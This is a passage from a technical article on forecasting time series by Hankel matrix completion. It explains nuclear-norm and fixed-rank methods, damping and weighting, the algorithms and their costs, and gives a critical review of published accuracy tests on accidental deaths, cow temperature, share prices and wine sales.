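$$q_k = e^{-\alpha k/2}\, p_k .$$

Suppose we want to minimise the nuclear norm of the damped matrix $S(q)$ while treating errors in the original observations equally:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert S(q)\rVert_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{n} (p_k - p_{0,k})^2 \le \tau^2 .$$

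Let $q_{0,k} = e^{-\alpha k/2} p_{0,k}$ be the damped observations. Since $p_k = e^{\alpha k/2} q_k$, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\alpha k}\,(q_k - q_{0,k})^2 \le \tau^2 .$$

This is the ordinary nuclear norm problem for the damped series, with exponential weights. We can therefore damp the observations, complete the matrix with weights $e^{\alpha k}$, and multiply the $k$th term of the result by $e^{\alpha k/2}$ to return to the original scale. This equivalence is Gillard and Usevich's Proposition 4.6.

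The exponential weights here only compensate for the change of scale. Undoing the damping magnifies errors in later values more, so those errors have to count for more. Uniform weights on the damped series would amount to weights of $e^{-\alpha k}$ on the original series, so the newest observations would count least.

Damping multiplies row $i$ of the Hankel matrix by $c^i$ and column $j$ by $c^{j-1}$, which changes the matrix's nuclear norm but not its rank. It also multiplies every root of the recurrence by $c$, which can turn growth into decay.

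The series 2, 4 shows the effect. Without damping, the nuclear norm forecasts 2, while the lowest-rank forecast is 8. With $c = 1/4$, the calculation is:

| | First value | Second value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | 2 | 4 | ? |
| Multiply by 1/4, 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 | ? |
| Minimise the nuclear norm | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Multiply by 4, 16, 64 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Weaker damping is enough here. With $c = 1/2$, the damped observations are 1 and 1, which also give a forecast of 8. Between $c = 1/2$ and $c = 1$, the forecast is $2/c^2$, so $c = 0.6$ gives about 5.56.

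### Weighting without damping

When $\tau = 0$, the misfit is zero whatever the weights are, so only damping can change the forecast.

Weights don't correct the forecast for the series 2, 4 when the tolerance is positive either. Let $a$ and $b$ be the fitted values. The nuclear norm of the undamped matrix is at least $2b$, with equality when $b \ge a$ and the forecast is $a$. Lowering $b$ and leaving $a$ at 2 therefore reduces the norm most. The forecast stays at 2 under every choice of weights until the tolerance is large enough for $b$ to fall below 2.

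Gillard and Usevich infer from their proposition that exponential weighting may help with growing series, but the proposition supports this only if the forecaster also damps the series. They forecast accidental deaths using exponential weights with the undamped matrix, so any benefit there must come from the greater weight on recent months.

Weights can still reduce the shrinkage described in the previous section. When two observations both equal 1 and the tolerance is 0.173, uniform weights give a forecast of 0.71. Giving the second observation four times the weight of the first, while keeping the total weight the same, raises the forecast to 0.79. Without damping, the forecast stays below 1 for any positive weights and any positive tolerance.

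### What damping costs

Undoing the damping magnifies errors, and the magnification grows with each step ahead. With $c = 1/4$, an error of 0.01 in the damped forecast of 1/8 becomes an error of 0.64 in the forecast of 8. The same damped error one step later would become 2.56. Mild damping is much safer because, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the magnification grows by only 2.5% per step, or 35% over twelve steps.

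Damping also changes which forecasts the nuclear norm favours. The table returns to the level series 1, 1, with uniform weights on the original observations and the same tolerance of 0.173:

| Damping factor $c$ | Fitted past | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 0.97, 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 0.58 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.83, 0.97 | 1.14 |

Without damping, the fitted series falls. With strong damping, later values add so little to the nuclear norm that lowering the first value reduces the norm more, and the fitted series rises. The observations are level in every row, so the choice of $c$ alone determines whether the forecast rises or falls.

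Very strong damping can also remove the stability that makes the nuclear norm useful. It brings all the roots close to zero, where the nuclear norm and the rank give the same forecast. For example, for the doubling series with one error (1, 2, 4.1, 8), strong enough damping in a four-by-four matrix with $\tau = 0$ gives the same unstable forecasts as exact completion.

The forecaster needs enough damping to offset real growth and no more. For a single exponential without noise, the damping is enough if it makes the series decay, so $\alpha = 0.05$ covers growth up to 2.5% per step. Series with several components may need more, and there is no useful general formula for how much.

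### Window length with a fixed rank

In their 2022 review, Gillard and Usevich show that the window length does not affect the closest fit of rank $r$, provided both dimensions of the matrix exceed $r$ and the weights on the series stay the same. Changing the window then does not change which series satisfy the rank limit. Some researchers, including Markovsky, therefore argue there is no reason to use more than $r + 1$ rows.

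The result doesn't apply if the Frobenius norm sets the weights, because those weights change with the window. For six observations, the weights are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 when the Hankel matrix has two rows and 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 when it has three. A shorter window makes the weights more even.

A short window is less suitable for SSA because SSA smooths the matrix only once and has to separate the signal from the noise in that step. In a long series made of a wave and a constant, the overlap between the two components shrinks in proportion to $1/\min(L, K)$, so a window of about half the series separates them best. Zvonarev and Golyandina found that this window gave one of the best results after one round of smoothing but poor accuracy after many rounds, when the uneven weights mattered more.

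### Window length with the nuclear norm

The forecast from minimizing the nuclear norm depends on the shape of the matrix even when the weights have no effect. For the exact series 1, 2, 4, 8, the forecast is about 4.58 when the matrix has two rows and 5 when it has three.

For a single exponential, Gillard and Usevich proved that their bound $C(\rho)$ is smallest when the matrix is square, or when its dimensions differ by one if it can't be square. The simplest case is a constant series, where the bound is $(m+1)/\sqrt{LK}$. The length of the completed series fixes $L + K$, so $LK$ is largest, and the bound smallest, when $L$ and $K$ are as close as possible.

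The gain from changing the matrix's shape can be small. Gillard and Usevich used a 24 by 55 matrix to forecast six months of accidental deaths from 72 months of data. For a constant series, that matrix gives a bound of 0.193, while a 39 by 40 matrix would give 0.177. Both are far below the limit of 1. For a series that grows by 10% per step, switching to the 39 by 40 matrix would lower the bound by only about 0.5%.

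A matrix closer to square also allows more complicated series. The theorem on series with small roots covers ranks up to half of $\min(L, K) + 1$, which means up to 12 with 24 rows and up to 20 with 39. A straight line plus a full annual pattern can have rank 13, but it doesn't decay quickly as the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of it with either matrix.

These results concern exact data and don't show which window is best for noisy data. Gillard and Usevich's forecasting examples use matrices that are far from square, including a 28 by 48 matrix for the cow's temperature. They took that window length from an earlier SSA study of the same series.

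## How are the forecasts computed?

Algorithms for the nuclear norm problems can reach the best answer from any starting point, but each step is slow when the series is long. Steps can be much faster in algorithms for the fixed-rank problem, although these may stop at a series that isn't the closest one. A general-purpose solver is fast enough for a few dozen observations, but the forecaster needs methods that never store the whole Hankel matrix when there are thousands.

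### The nuclear norm as a semidefinite program

A **semidefinite program** minimises a linear function of some unknowns, subject to the condition that a symmetric matrix built from them has no negative eigenvalues. To write the nuclear norm this way, we add two symmetric matrices of unknowns, $W_1$ with $L$ rows and $W_2$ with $K$ rows:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12(\operatorname{tr} W_1 + \operatorname{tr} W_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{pmatrix} W_1 & S(p) \\ S(p)^{\mathsf T} & W_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

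Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\succeq 0$ means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For any given series $p$, the minimum is the nuclear norm of $S(p)$. For example, if $S(p)$ is a single number $x$, the condition requires nonnegative $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $w_1 w_2 \ge x^2$, so their smallest possible average is $|x|$, which is the nuclear norm of $x$. The forecaster also requires the observed values to stay fixed or within the tolerance.

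A forecaster can enter this problem in CVX, a MATLAB package that converts it to a standard form and passes it to a solver. The solver usually uses an interior-point method, which starts at a point where all the eigenvalues are positive and adds a penalty that becomes infinite as any eigenvalue approaches zero. The solver then takes Newton steps, which use second derivatives, while gradually reducing the penalty.

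$W_1$ and $W_2$ limit the size of the problems that can be solved. For the accidental-deaths matrix, with 24 rows and 55 columns, they add 1,840 unknowns to the 78 values of the series, which is manageable. For a series of 1,000 values in a nearly square matrix, they add about 251,000, and a solver that stored every second derivative would need about 500 gigabytes of memory.

Liu and Vandenberghe developed an interior-point method that exploits the problem's structure. Fazel, Pong and colleagues (2013) estimate in *Hankel Matrix Rank Minimization with Applications to System Identification and Realization* that each iteration takes roughly $LK(n+m)^2$ operations. If the matrix is square, doubling the length of the series therefore makes each iteration take about 16 times as long. The code is on CVXOPT's *Nuclear norm approximation* page, but it requires Python 2.7, which has had no official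 support since 2020.

### One iteration of a first-order method

First-order methods avoid second derivatives. Fazel and colleagues studied several, including the **alternating direction method of multipliers** (ADMM). To see how it works, take the penalty version of the problem, with half the squared misfit plus $\gamma$ times the nuclear norm. The method keeps a series $p$, a matrix $X$ that has to equal $S(p)$ only at the end, and a matrix $C$ that accumulates the differences between them. For forecasting, one iteration looks like this:

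1. Compute the singular value decomposition of $S(p) + C$. Subtract $\gamma/\beta$ from every singular value, stopping at zero, and call the result $X$. This operation is soft-thresholding, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the user chooses.
2. Average each anti-diagonal of $X - C$, which gives the closest Hankel matrix. Let $h_k$ be the average on the $k$th anti-diagonal and $t_k$ the number of cells there.
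3. Set each future value to $h_k$. Pull each observed value back towards the data:

$$p_k = \frac{w_k\, p_{0,k} + \beta t_k h_k}{w_k + \beta t_k} .$$

4. Add $S(p) - X$ to $C$.

If the observed values have to stay exact, step 3 simply restores them.

In an example with observations 1, 1, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the iteration starts from the series 1, 1, 1. Its two-by-two Hankel matrix has singular values 2 and 0. Soft-thresholding reduces the 2 to 1.9, so every entry of $X$ is 0.95. Step 3 then gives the new series 0.975, 0.967 and 0.95. A second iteration gives 0.964, 0.942 and 0.906, and further iterations approach the solution found earlier, 0.97, 0.83 and 0.71.

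Fazel and colleagues proved that ADMM converges to a solution. In their more general problem, step 3 has no simple formula, so they replace it with a single corrective step. Each iteration needs one singular value decomposition, which takes time proportional to $L^2K$ when $L$ is the smaller dimension. Doubling the length of the series therefore makes each iteration take about 8 times as long.

Fazel and colleagues tested their methods on systems with recorded inputs and outputs, using matrices much larger than those in most forecasting examples. With a matrix of 110 rows and 1,869 columns, ADMM took between 4 and 24 seconds, depending on the penalty. With 420 rows and 3,749 columns, it took between 30 seconds and about 10 minutes. In both cases, ADMM needed the most iterations with the largest penalty. They also found that their fastest first-order methods were much faster than Liu and Vandenberghe's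 interior-point code.

An accelerated gradient method was usually the fastest in these tests when the penalty was small. But unlike ADMM, it requires every value of the series to appear in the misfit. Future values don't appear there, so a forecaster can't use the method without modifying it.

### Butcher and Gillard's alternating algorithm

Butcher and Gillard (2017), in *Simple nuclear norm based algorithms for imputing missing data and forecasting*, used CVX inside a short loop:

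1. Choose a window length and a rank $r$. Set $\tau$ to the Frobenius distance between the data matrix and its closest matrix of rank $r$.
2. Minimise the nuclear norm over Hankel matrices within $\tau$ of the data, with the observed values fixed.
3. Average the anti-diagonals. To keep the observed values exact, stop here.
4. Otherwise, take the matrix just obtained as the new data. Minimise the nuclear norm within $\tau$ of it, now letting the observed values move, and average again.
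5. Repeat step 4 as often as desired.

The averaging has no effect if the solver is accurate, because the minimisation already allows only Hankel matrices.

Each repetition of step 4 can move the series up to $\tau$ further from the original observations, because each pass measures distance from the previous result. With a fixed $\tau$, enough passes would shrink the whole series to zero. Butcher and Gillard noticed that the fit seemed to get worse with more passes and left the reason for later work. They cite a convergence theorem for alternating projections between two convex sets, but it doesn't apply to step 4, which isn't a projection onto a fixed set.

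### Cadzow iterations

The simplest algorithm for the fixed-rank problem is **Cadzow iterations**, which repeat the two smoothing operations of SSA (truncation to rank $r$ and anti-diagonal averaging) until the series stops changing. A recurrence then gives the forecast.

Repeating these steps brings the matrix closer to being both Hankel and of rank $r$. Gillard and Usevich review the convergence proofs. For rank 1, the iterations always converge. For higher ranks, mathematicians have proved only that a subsequence converges, so the iterations return ever closer to some series but might not settle there. The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per pass near a well-behaved solution, and almost all low-rank Hankel matrices are well-behaved.

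Even when the iterations converge, they may not reach the closest series. Take the series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 with a window length of 2 and a target rank of 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are at right angles and the second is longer, so truncating to rank 1 replaces the first row with zeros. Averaging then halves the second and fourth values of the series. The same thing happens on every pass:

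| Pass | Series |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0, 1 |
| Limit | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The limit has rank 1, but its squared Frobenius distance from the data is 4, compared with 2.49 for an exponential that grows by about 4.5% per step. The limit also isn't continuable, so it gives no forecast.

The iterations miss the series closest to the data because each pass finds the low-rank matrix nearest to the current one, without using the original data. A partial remedy that takes little computation is to multiply the final series by the constant that brings it closest to the data, which doesn't change its rank. In this example the best constant is 1, so nothing improves.

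A more thorough remedy is to return to the original data at each pass. One method projects the original matrix onto the Hankel matrices that lie in a flat approximation to the set of rank-$r$ matrices. It converges much faster near a solution, but each pass takes more computation. Another method starts from many random points, mixes some of the original data back in after each pass, and adds random noise to escape local minima. Under suitable conditions, it converges to the best fit. Gillard and Usevich compared this second method with ordinary Cadzow iterations and variable projection, described below, on 1,000 noisy versions of a growing wave with 20 values. They found only marginal differences, but suggest that larger problems might show bigger ones.

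### Faster operations on Hankel matrices

Both steps of a Cadzow iteration can use the **fast Fourier transform** (FFT), a quick way to multiply polynomials. Suppose that truncation leaves the rank-1 matrix whose rows are 1, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 8. This is the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 2, 4). Its anti-diagonal sums are the coefficients of

$$(1 + 2z)(1 + 2z + 4z^2) = 1 + 4z + 8z^2 + 8z^3 .$$

Dividing by the number of cells on each anti-diagonal (1, 2, 2 and 1) gives the series 1, 2, 4, 8. For rank $r$, there are $r$ such products to add.

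Multiplying a Hankel matrix by a vector is a similar calculation, and a program can find the largest singular values through repeated multiplications of this kind. One pass then takes on the order of $rN\log N$ operations for a series of $N$ values. The program also doesn't need to store the matrix, which would have 25 million cells for a series of 10,000 values.

These savings matter less for short series. *Hankel low-rank matrix approximation for gravitational-wave data analysis* reports that Cadzow iterations typically take at most about a millisecond per observation, even with a full singular value decomposition. The series in its main tests had 400 values.

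### Searching over recurrences

**Variable projection** reduces the fixed-rank problem to a search over the coefficients of the recurrence. For a trial recurrence $\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_r)$, finding the closest series that follows it is an ordinary least-squares problem with an explicit solution. Let $G$ be the matrix with $n - r$ rows that contains $\theta$ in its first row, shifted one place to the right in each later row. A series follows the recurrence if $Gp = 0$, and the smallest squared misfit is

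$$f(\theta) = (Gp_0)^{\mathsf T}\,(G W^{-1} G^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\, G p_0 ,$$

where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of weights. The vector $Gp_0$ contains the amounts by which the data break the recurrence.

For the series 1, 2, 4.1, 8 and the doubling recurrence, these amounts are 0, 0.1 and −0.2, and $f$ is 0.0081. With a growth factor of 1.5, $f$ is 3.69. The minimum of $f$ is about 0.0058, at a growth factor of about 1.984, which gives the closest rank-1 fit used earlier. The search is over only the growth factor, although the fitted series has four values.

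The matrix to be inverted has nonzero entries only near its diagonal, so the calculation is fast. According to Gillard and Usevich, the amount of computation needed for $f$ and its gradient is proportional to $rN$. Standard methods such as Gauss–Newton can minimise $f$, but they find only a local minimum, so the result depends on the starting point.

The formula uses the inverse of each weight, so it fails for missing values, which have weight zero. Markovsky and Usevich published a version for missing data in 2013. For each trial recurrence, it calculates the missing values and the changes to the observed ones together, again by an explicit formula. Gillard and Usevich note that this version is harder to implement efficiently. A plain forecast doesn't need this version, because the forecaster can fit the past alone, but it is useful when the past also has gaps.

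### Searching over factors

Another way to limit the rank is to write the matrix as a product $AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. Such a product can't have rank above $r$, but it usually isn't Hankel. The factorisation method of Ishteva and colleagues therefore minimises the weighted misfit plus

$$\mu\,\lVert AB - \mathcal{H}(AB)\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ averages the anti-diagonals. With $B$ fixed, finding the best $A$ is a least-squares problem, and vice versa, so the method alternates between them. It starts with a small $\mu$, so that the factors can first fit the data, and raises it until the product is almost exactly Hankel. Missing entries cause no difficulty because they can have zero weight.

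The algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues published in November 2026 also alternates between two factors, but it imposes the Hankel structure as an exact linear constraint. It has three parts:

1. Fix one factor and find the best value of the other under the constraints, then switch. Stop when neither factor changes noticeably.
2. Test the result by calculating how the objective curves in every direction that the constraints allow. If it curves downwards in some direction, the point is a saddle point and not a minimum.
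3. At a saddle point, move in that direction until the objective falls, then return to the first part.

If no direction curves downwards, the algorithm stops. For a Hankel problem, some directions are always flat, because doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged. Those directions don't matter, but if any others are flat, the test can't show whether the point is a minimum.

A more serious problem is that the alternation can't change the recurrence it starts with. Suppose that $A$ is the column (1, 1.5). For $AB$ to be Hankel, $B$ must be a multiple of (1, 1.5, 2.25). With that $B$ fixed, $A$ must be a multiple of (1, 1.5). The alternation can change the size of the series but never its growth factor of 1.5, even if the data are 1, 2, 4.1, 8, which roughly double at each step. The same happens at any rank below both dimensions of the matrix, because either factor alone determines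 the recurrence. The test for saddle points can't help, since it assumes that the first part has reached a point where the objective is level. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the objective stops falling, which doesn't guarantee that the first part has reached such a point.

Other parts of their procedure may make up for the problem. They suggest adding small random changes to the initial factors, or beginning with a few Cadzow iterations. When they forecast the cow's temperature, they also switched between their algorithm and alternating projections, which made convergence much faster.

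The time for ten iterations grew roughly as $N^{2.5}$ for $N$ by $N$ Hankel matrices of weather data, compared with $N^{1.8}$ for ordinary matrices of traffic data. The Hankel tests used $N$ equal to 10, 20, 40 and 80 and a target rank of 5, with entries removed at random with probability one half. The longest weather series had only 159 values, so the exponent of 2.5 may not hold for much longer ones.

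The table shows how much slower each method gets when the series doubles in length, assuming a fixed rank and, for methods that use a matrix, a nearly square one. It doesn't account for changes in the number of iterations.

| Method | Growth in cost | Slowdown when the length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| General semidefinite solver, no use of structure | $N^6$ | 64 times |
| Specialised interior-point method | $N^4$ | 16 times |
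| First-order method with a full decomposition | $N^3$ | 8 times |
| Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm | about $N^{2.5}$, measured | 5.7 times |
| Cadzow iterations with the FFT | $N\log N$ | slightly over 2 times |
| Variable projection | $N$ | 2 times |

### Approximation without reading the whole series

All these methods have to read every observation. *Sublinear Time Low-Rank Approximation of Hankel Matrices* (Kapralov, Musco and Sheth, 2025) shows that this isn't always necessary. Its algorithm approximates an $N$ by $N$ Hankel matrix in time that grows only as a power of $\log N$ and $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the relative error allowed. The approximation is also a Hankel matrix, with rank of order $\log N \log(1/\epsilon)$.

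The algorithm is fast because most of the work doesn't depend on the data. Kapralov and colleagues proved that there is always a good approximation made of a fixed collection of exponentials plus corrections in the upper left and lower right corners. The exponentials depend only on $N$ and $\epsilon$. The algorithm estimates the corrections by averaging the first and last few anti-diagonals, and it estimates the coefficients of the exponentials from a random sample of entries. It succeeds with probability at least 9/10.

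The theorem applies only to matrices that have no negative eigenvalues, apart from noise. The halving series qualifies, but the straight line 1, 2, 3 doesn't, because its two-by-two matrix has determinant −1 and so has a negative eigenvalue. A series with a seasonal wave doesn't qualify, because a wave always produces a negative eigenvalue once the matrix is large enough. If we treat the wave as noise, the theorem's error bound grows in proportion to the wave's size.

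The algorithm also doesn't find the closest series of a rank the forecaster chooses. Kapralov and colleagues note that nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time except in a few special cases. The algorithm doesn't complete a matrix either, because it has to read the last anti-diagonals to estimate the lower right corner, and in a forecasting problem those values are missing.

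## How accurate have the forecasts been?

On the few short series that researchers have tried, Hankel completion forecasts about as well as established methods. This evidence is weak because most of the tests use one series and one forecast period, and because researchers chose the settings behind the best results by checking them against the values to be forecast. The most recent test, on share prices, shows no forecasting skill.

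### Accidental deaths in the United States

The most detailed test uses the accidental-deaths series. The task is to forecast January to June 1979 from the 72 monthly counts for 1973 to 1978. In 2018, Gillard and Usevich compared completion with four other methods, using forecasts from a textbook by Brockwell and Davis for those four. They measured accuracy by the **root mean square error** (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which counts one large error more heavily than several small ones with the same total.

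Two of the four rival methods were SARIMA models, which start from the value a year earlier and adjust it for recent and year-old shocks. They had RMSEs of 583 and 501 deaths. The Holt–Winters method, which keeps updating its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, had an RMSE of 401. ARAR, which transforms the series to shorten its memory and then fits an autoregressive model, had the lowest RMSE of the four, at 253.

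For completion, Gillard and Usevich used a window length of 24 and minimised the nuclear norm within a tolerance. They tried three weighting schemes, and set the tolerance from SSA fits of three different ranks:

| Weighting | Rank 3 | Rank 6 | Rank 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapezoid | 485 | 404 | 336 |
| Uniform | 425 | 357 | 295 |
| Exponential, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 472 | 308 | 247 |

All nine settings beat both SARIMA models, and five beat Holt–Winters, but only one beat ARAR. The nine settings average 370, which is a better guide than 247 to what a forecaster could expect without knowing in advance which setting would be most accurate.

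A simple forecast that repeats the counts for January to June 1978 has an RMSE of about 339. Five of the nine completions did worse, as did Holt–Winters and both SARIMA models.

The 2018 comparison also leaves out SSA, the method most similar to completion. Hassani (2007), in *Singular Spectrum Analysis*, had already used SSA to forecast the same six months, with the same window length of 24 and a rank of 12. Hassani reported a mean absolute error of 180, and the published forecasts give an RMSE of about 278. Completion with a tolerance from a rank-12 SSA fit had a higher RMSE than this with trapezoid and uniform weights, and a lower one with exponential weights. Even the best completion in the table has a mean absolute error of about 196, so SSA is more accurate on that measure.

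### How much depends on one month?

The best completion had a lower error than ARAR, 247 against 253, but the difference is too small to mean much. March 1979 had 8,363 deaths, and all nine completions forecast too few. That month alone accounts for 57% of the best completion's total squared error. If there had been 120 more deaths that March, an increase of 1.4%, ARAR would have been more accurate.

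The table shows a fairly consistent effect of the settings. Trapezoid weights, which give the newest months little influence, were the worst at every rank. Exponential weights were the best at ranks 6 and 12, but not at rank 3. Gillard and Usevich concluded that recent observations should count more, which is plausible for this series. But the nine forecasts all use the same data, so they aren't independent evidence for that conclusion.

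Gillard and Usevich also write that the forecast improves as the rank increases, "or more formally, as τ increases". The second half of this remark is reversed, because a higher-rank SSA fit is closer to the data and so gives a smaller tolerance $\tau$. The table therefore shows that the error falls as $\tau$ falls.

The February forecasts suggest why. The true count was 7,406, the lowest of the six. With uniform weights, completion predicted 8,219 with the tolerance from rank 3, 8,007 with the one from rank 6 and 7,704 with the one from rank 12. A loose tolerance lets the nuclear norm remove the weaker seasonal waves, which flattens the annual pattern.

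Gillard and Usevich then scanned many combinations of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ for the exponential weights. The lowest RMSE was 220, at $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\tau = 8000$. They found this setting by computing the error on the six held-out months, which a forecaster in December 1978 couldn't have done, so 220 is the error the method could have achieved with hindsight.

The best-performing setting is also hard to reconcile with the table. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a tolerance $\tau$ of 8,000 allows the fitted values to differ from the past data by about 780 deaths in a typical month. The six held-out counts have a standard deviation of about 690, so a fit this loose should flatten most of the seasonal pattern. Perhaps the scan used a different scale for $\tau$, or the value is a misprint.

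Butcher and Gillard ran the same test a year earlier with their alternating algorithm. They used a tolerance from a rank-15 fit and got an RMSE of 289. Their listed forecasts for the four competing methods differ from the 2018 ones, although they cite the same textbook. In their version, ARAR has an RMSE of 228 and the SARIMA models have 514 and 431. The 2018 figures are probably right, because their underlying forecasts match those in Hassani's article. ARAR is more accurate than Butcher and Gillard's forecast in either version.

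Researchers have often tested forecasting methods on this series. For example, Hassani and Zhigljavsky (2008) used it again to examine two further variants of SSA. When researchers develop several methods while looking at the same six months, some will forecast those months well by luck.

### Simulated waves

Simulations avoid this problem because a researcher can generate as many new series as needed. Gillard and Usevich simulated two waves with a period of ten steps:

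$$s_i = \cos(2\pi i/10) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_i = e^{0.02 i}\cos(2\pi i/10) .$$

Each series had 100 values, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The last $m$ values were removed and then forecast with a window length of 30, for every $m$ from 1 to 15. This was repeated 50 times with new noise.

Exponential weights gave the better forecasts, especially for the growing wave. A likely reason is that they reduce shrinkage of the recent values. The growing wave is about seven times as large at the end as at the beginning, so the nuclear norm falls most when the recent values shrink, and exponential weights penalize changes to those values more. More accurate recent measurements can't explain the difference, because the noise was equally large throughout.

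The simulations compare weighting schemes but include no other forecasting method. SSA would have been an obvious comparison, since it is well suited to the two waves, which both have rank 2. Gillard and Usevich also set the tolerance from a rank-2 fit, so the method had the benefit of the true rank. The results therefore support using exponential weights for growing series, but they don't show whether completion is worth using.

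### The temperature of a cow

The second real series in this literature records a cow's temperature on 75 consecutive mornings. According to R Documentation's *Temperature of a cow*, each value is the number of chirps an implanted thermometer emitted in five minutes, minus 800. The errors below are therefore in chirps, not degrees.

In their 2022 review, Gillard and Usevich forecast the last 14 mornings from the first 61, with a window length of 28. Their weights had the form $a e^{lj}$ for the $j$th morning, and they tried a range of values for both $a$ and $l$. The lowest RMSE was 4.99, at $a = 0.001$ and $l = 0.017$. An SSA forecast from an earlier book had an RMSE of 5.25.

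The difference is about a quarter of a chirp, and Gillard and Usevich again chose the settings by the error on the held-out values. Scanning $a$ also changes the overall size of the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same number makes the misfit more or less important relative to the nuclear norm, which has the same effect as changing the penalty $\gamma$. They therefore tuned the emphasis on recent mornings and the strength of the penalty together.

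As mentioned earlier, the best completion had full rank, so the result can't count as evidence that a short recurrence describes the cow's temperature.

The formula given in the review also does not reproduce this result. It minimises the misfit plus $\gamma$ times the nuclear norm, with $\gamma = 100$. With the best weights in the scan, or with equal weights of 1, that sum is smallest when every value of the series is zero, because moving the series away from zero always adds more to the penalty than it can remove from the misfit. The cow's readings were near 49 at the time, so forecasts of zero would have had errors close to 49, not 4.99. The calculation must have used a different formula, perhaps one with $\gamma$ multiplying the misfit.

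Chakraborty and colleagues later reported a lower error of 4.60 on the same 14 mornings. They limited the rank to 28 and used the small penalty described earlier, which pulls every entry towards the recent median of 49. They don't give the number of rows in their matrix. If it was 28, as in the earlier study, the rank limit would have had no effect. The missing values would then affect only the penalty, which is smallest when they all equal 49, so the exact solution would forecast 49 for every morning.

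So 4.60 may be the error of a constant forecast. If so, the median of the last 15 or so readings could have beaten both completion and SSA. With a matrix closer to square, the rank limit would have some effect and the forecast needn't be constant. None of these studies reports a comparison with a constant forecast, though one would have been easy to include.

### Share prices

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to forecast the daily returns of Google, NVIDIA, Exxon and Coca-Cola shares. For each share, they drew 1,000 random windows of eight closing prices, which give seven daily returns. They masked the last one, two or three returns and completed the Hankel matrix. They used the smallest rank that captured 95% of the sum of the squared singular values.

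The measure of success was the correlation between the true and the completed series, which averaged about 0.89 with one masked return, 0.81 with two and 0.73 with three. These figures would be astonishing if they were correlations between forecasts and outcomes, because daily returns are very hard to predict.

The correlations must include the known returns, which the method was given and only had to reproduce. A correlation requires at least two pairs of values, so it would be undefined for a single masked return. With two masked returns it could only be 1 or −1, but the median for Google is 0.889.

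In an invented example, the seven returns, in percent, are 1, −2, 1, 2, −1, −1 and 2, and the last is masked. A method that copies the first six and forecasts zero for the last gets a correlation of 0.88. A method that copies the first six and forecasts −2 instead of 2 still gets 0.56. Chakraborty and colleagues also reported how often the correlation exceeded 0.5, and this second forecast would be counted among those cases.

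We can estimate what a forecast of zero would score in general. Suppose that a method reproduces the known returns perfectly and forecasts zero for the $\nu$ masked ones. If the returns average about zero, the correlation is the square root of the share of the total squared returns that falls on the known days. With returns of similar size on all seven days, that is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{7-\nu}{7}} .$$

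| Masked returns | Reported averages for the four shares | Zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.76 |

The formula's values are slightly too favorable because returns vary in size from day to day. If returns were independent and normally distributed, a zero forecast would average about 0.92, 0.83 and 0.73, and the reported averages are no better.

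The figures show no sign of forecasting skill, but they don't prove that completion did worse than a forecast of zero. The rank limit keeps the method from reproducing the past perfectly, which lowers the correlation even if the forecasts are good. A test of skill would compare only the masked returns with their forecasts, across all 1,000 windows.

### Why gaps in the middle are easier

The method can also fill gaps within a series, a task called imputation. Imputation is usually easier than forecasting because the gap has observations on both sides.

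Forecasting can be much less accurate than filling a gap of the same length. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent shock. If the shocks have variance 1, the best forecast twelve steps ahead has an error variance of 12. If twelve values are missing from the middle of the series instead, the best estimates lie on a straight line between the two known neighbours, and their error variance peaks at about 3.2 near the centre of the gap.

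Butcher and Gillard tested both tasks in their wine example, which has a twelve-month gap in the middle and another at the end. The series covers 132 months, and they used a window length of 36. They compared the results with published errors for two versions of an earlier method:

| Method | Middle gap | Last 12 months | All 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm, observed values fixed | 277 | 281 | 279 |
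| Earlier method, version 1, $L = 36$ | 256 | 293 | 275 |
| Earlier method, version 2, $L = 36$ | 221 | 333 | 283 |
| Earlier method, version 2, $L = 60$ | 216 | 419 | 334 |

Butcher and Gillard call these numbers mean square errors, but they are RMSEs, since the totals add up only if they are. The total of 119 they give for their own method looks far better than the others because it is averaged over all 132 months, including the 108 that the method kept fixed and so got exactly right. Over the 24 missing months, the method's RMSE is 279, between the 275 and 283 of the two earlier versions with the same window length.

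The nuclear norm had the lowest error of the four on the forecast and the highest on the middle gap. Its two errors were almost equal, while the earlier method had a much lower error on the gap than on the forecast. One reason for caution is that wine sales fluctuated less in later years, which made the last twelve months easier to forecast.

Letting the observed values change made the wine forecasts worse. Between the first pass and the fifth, the error on the last twelve months rose from 281 to 343 with the tolerance from a rank-10 fit, and to 316 with the smaller tolerance from a rank-15 fit. The first pass, which kept the observed values fixed, gave the same errors with both tolerances. On the middle gap, further passes sometimes reduced the error slightly, to a low of 268 after four passes with the smaller tolerance.

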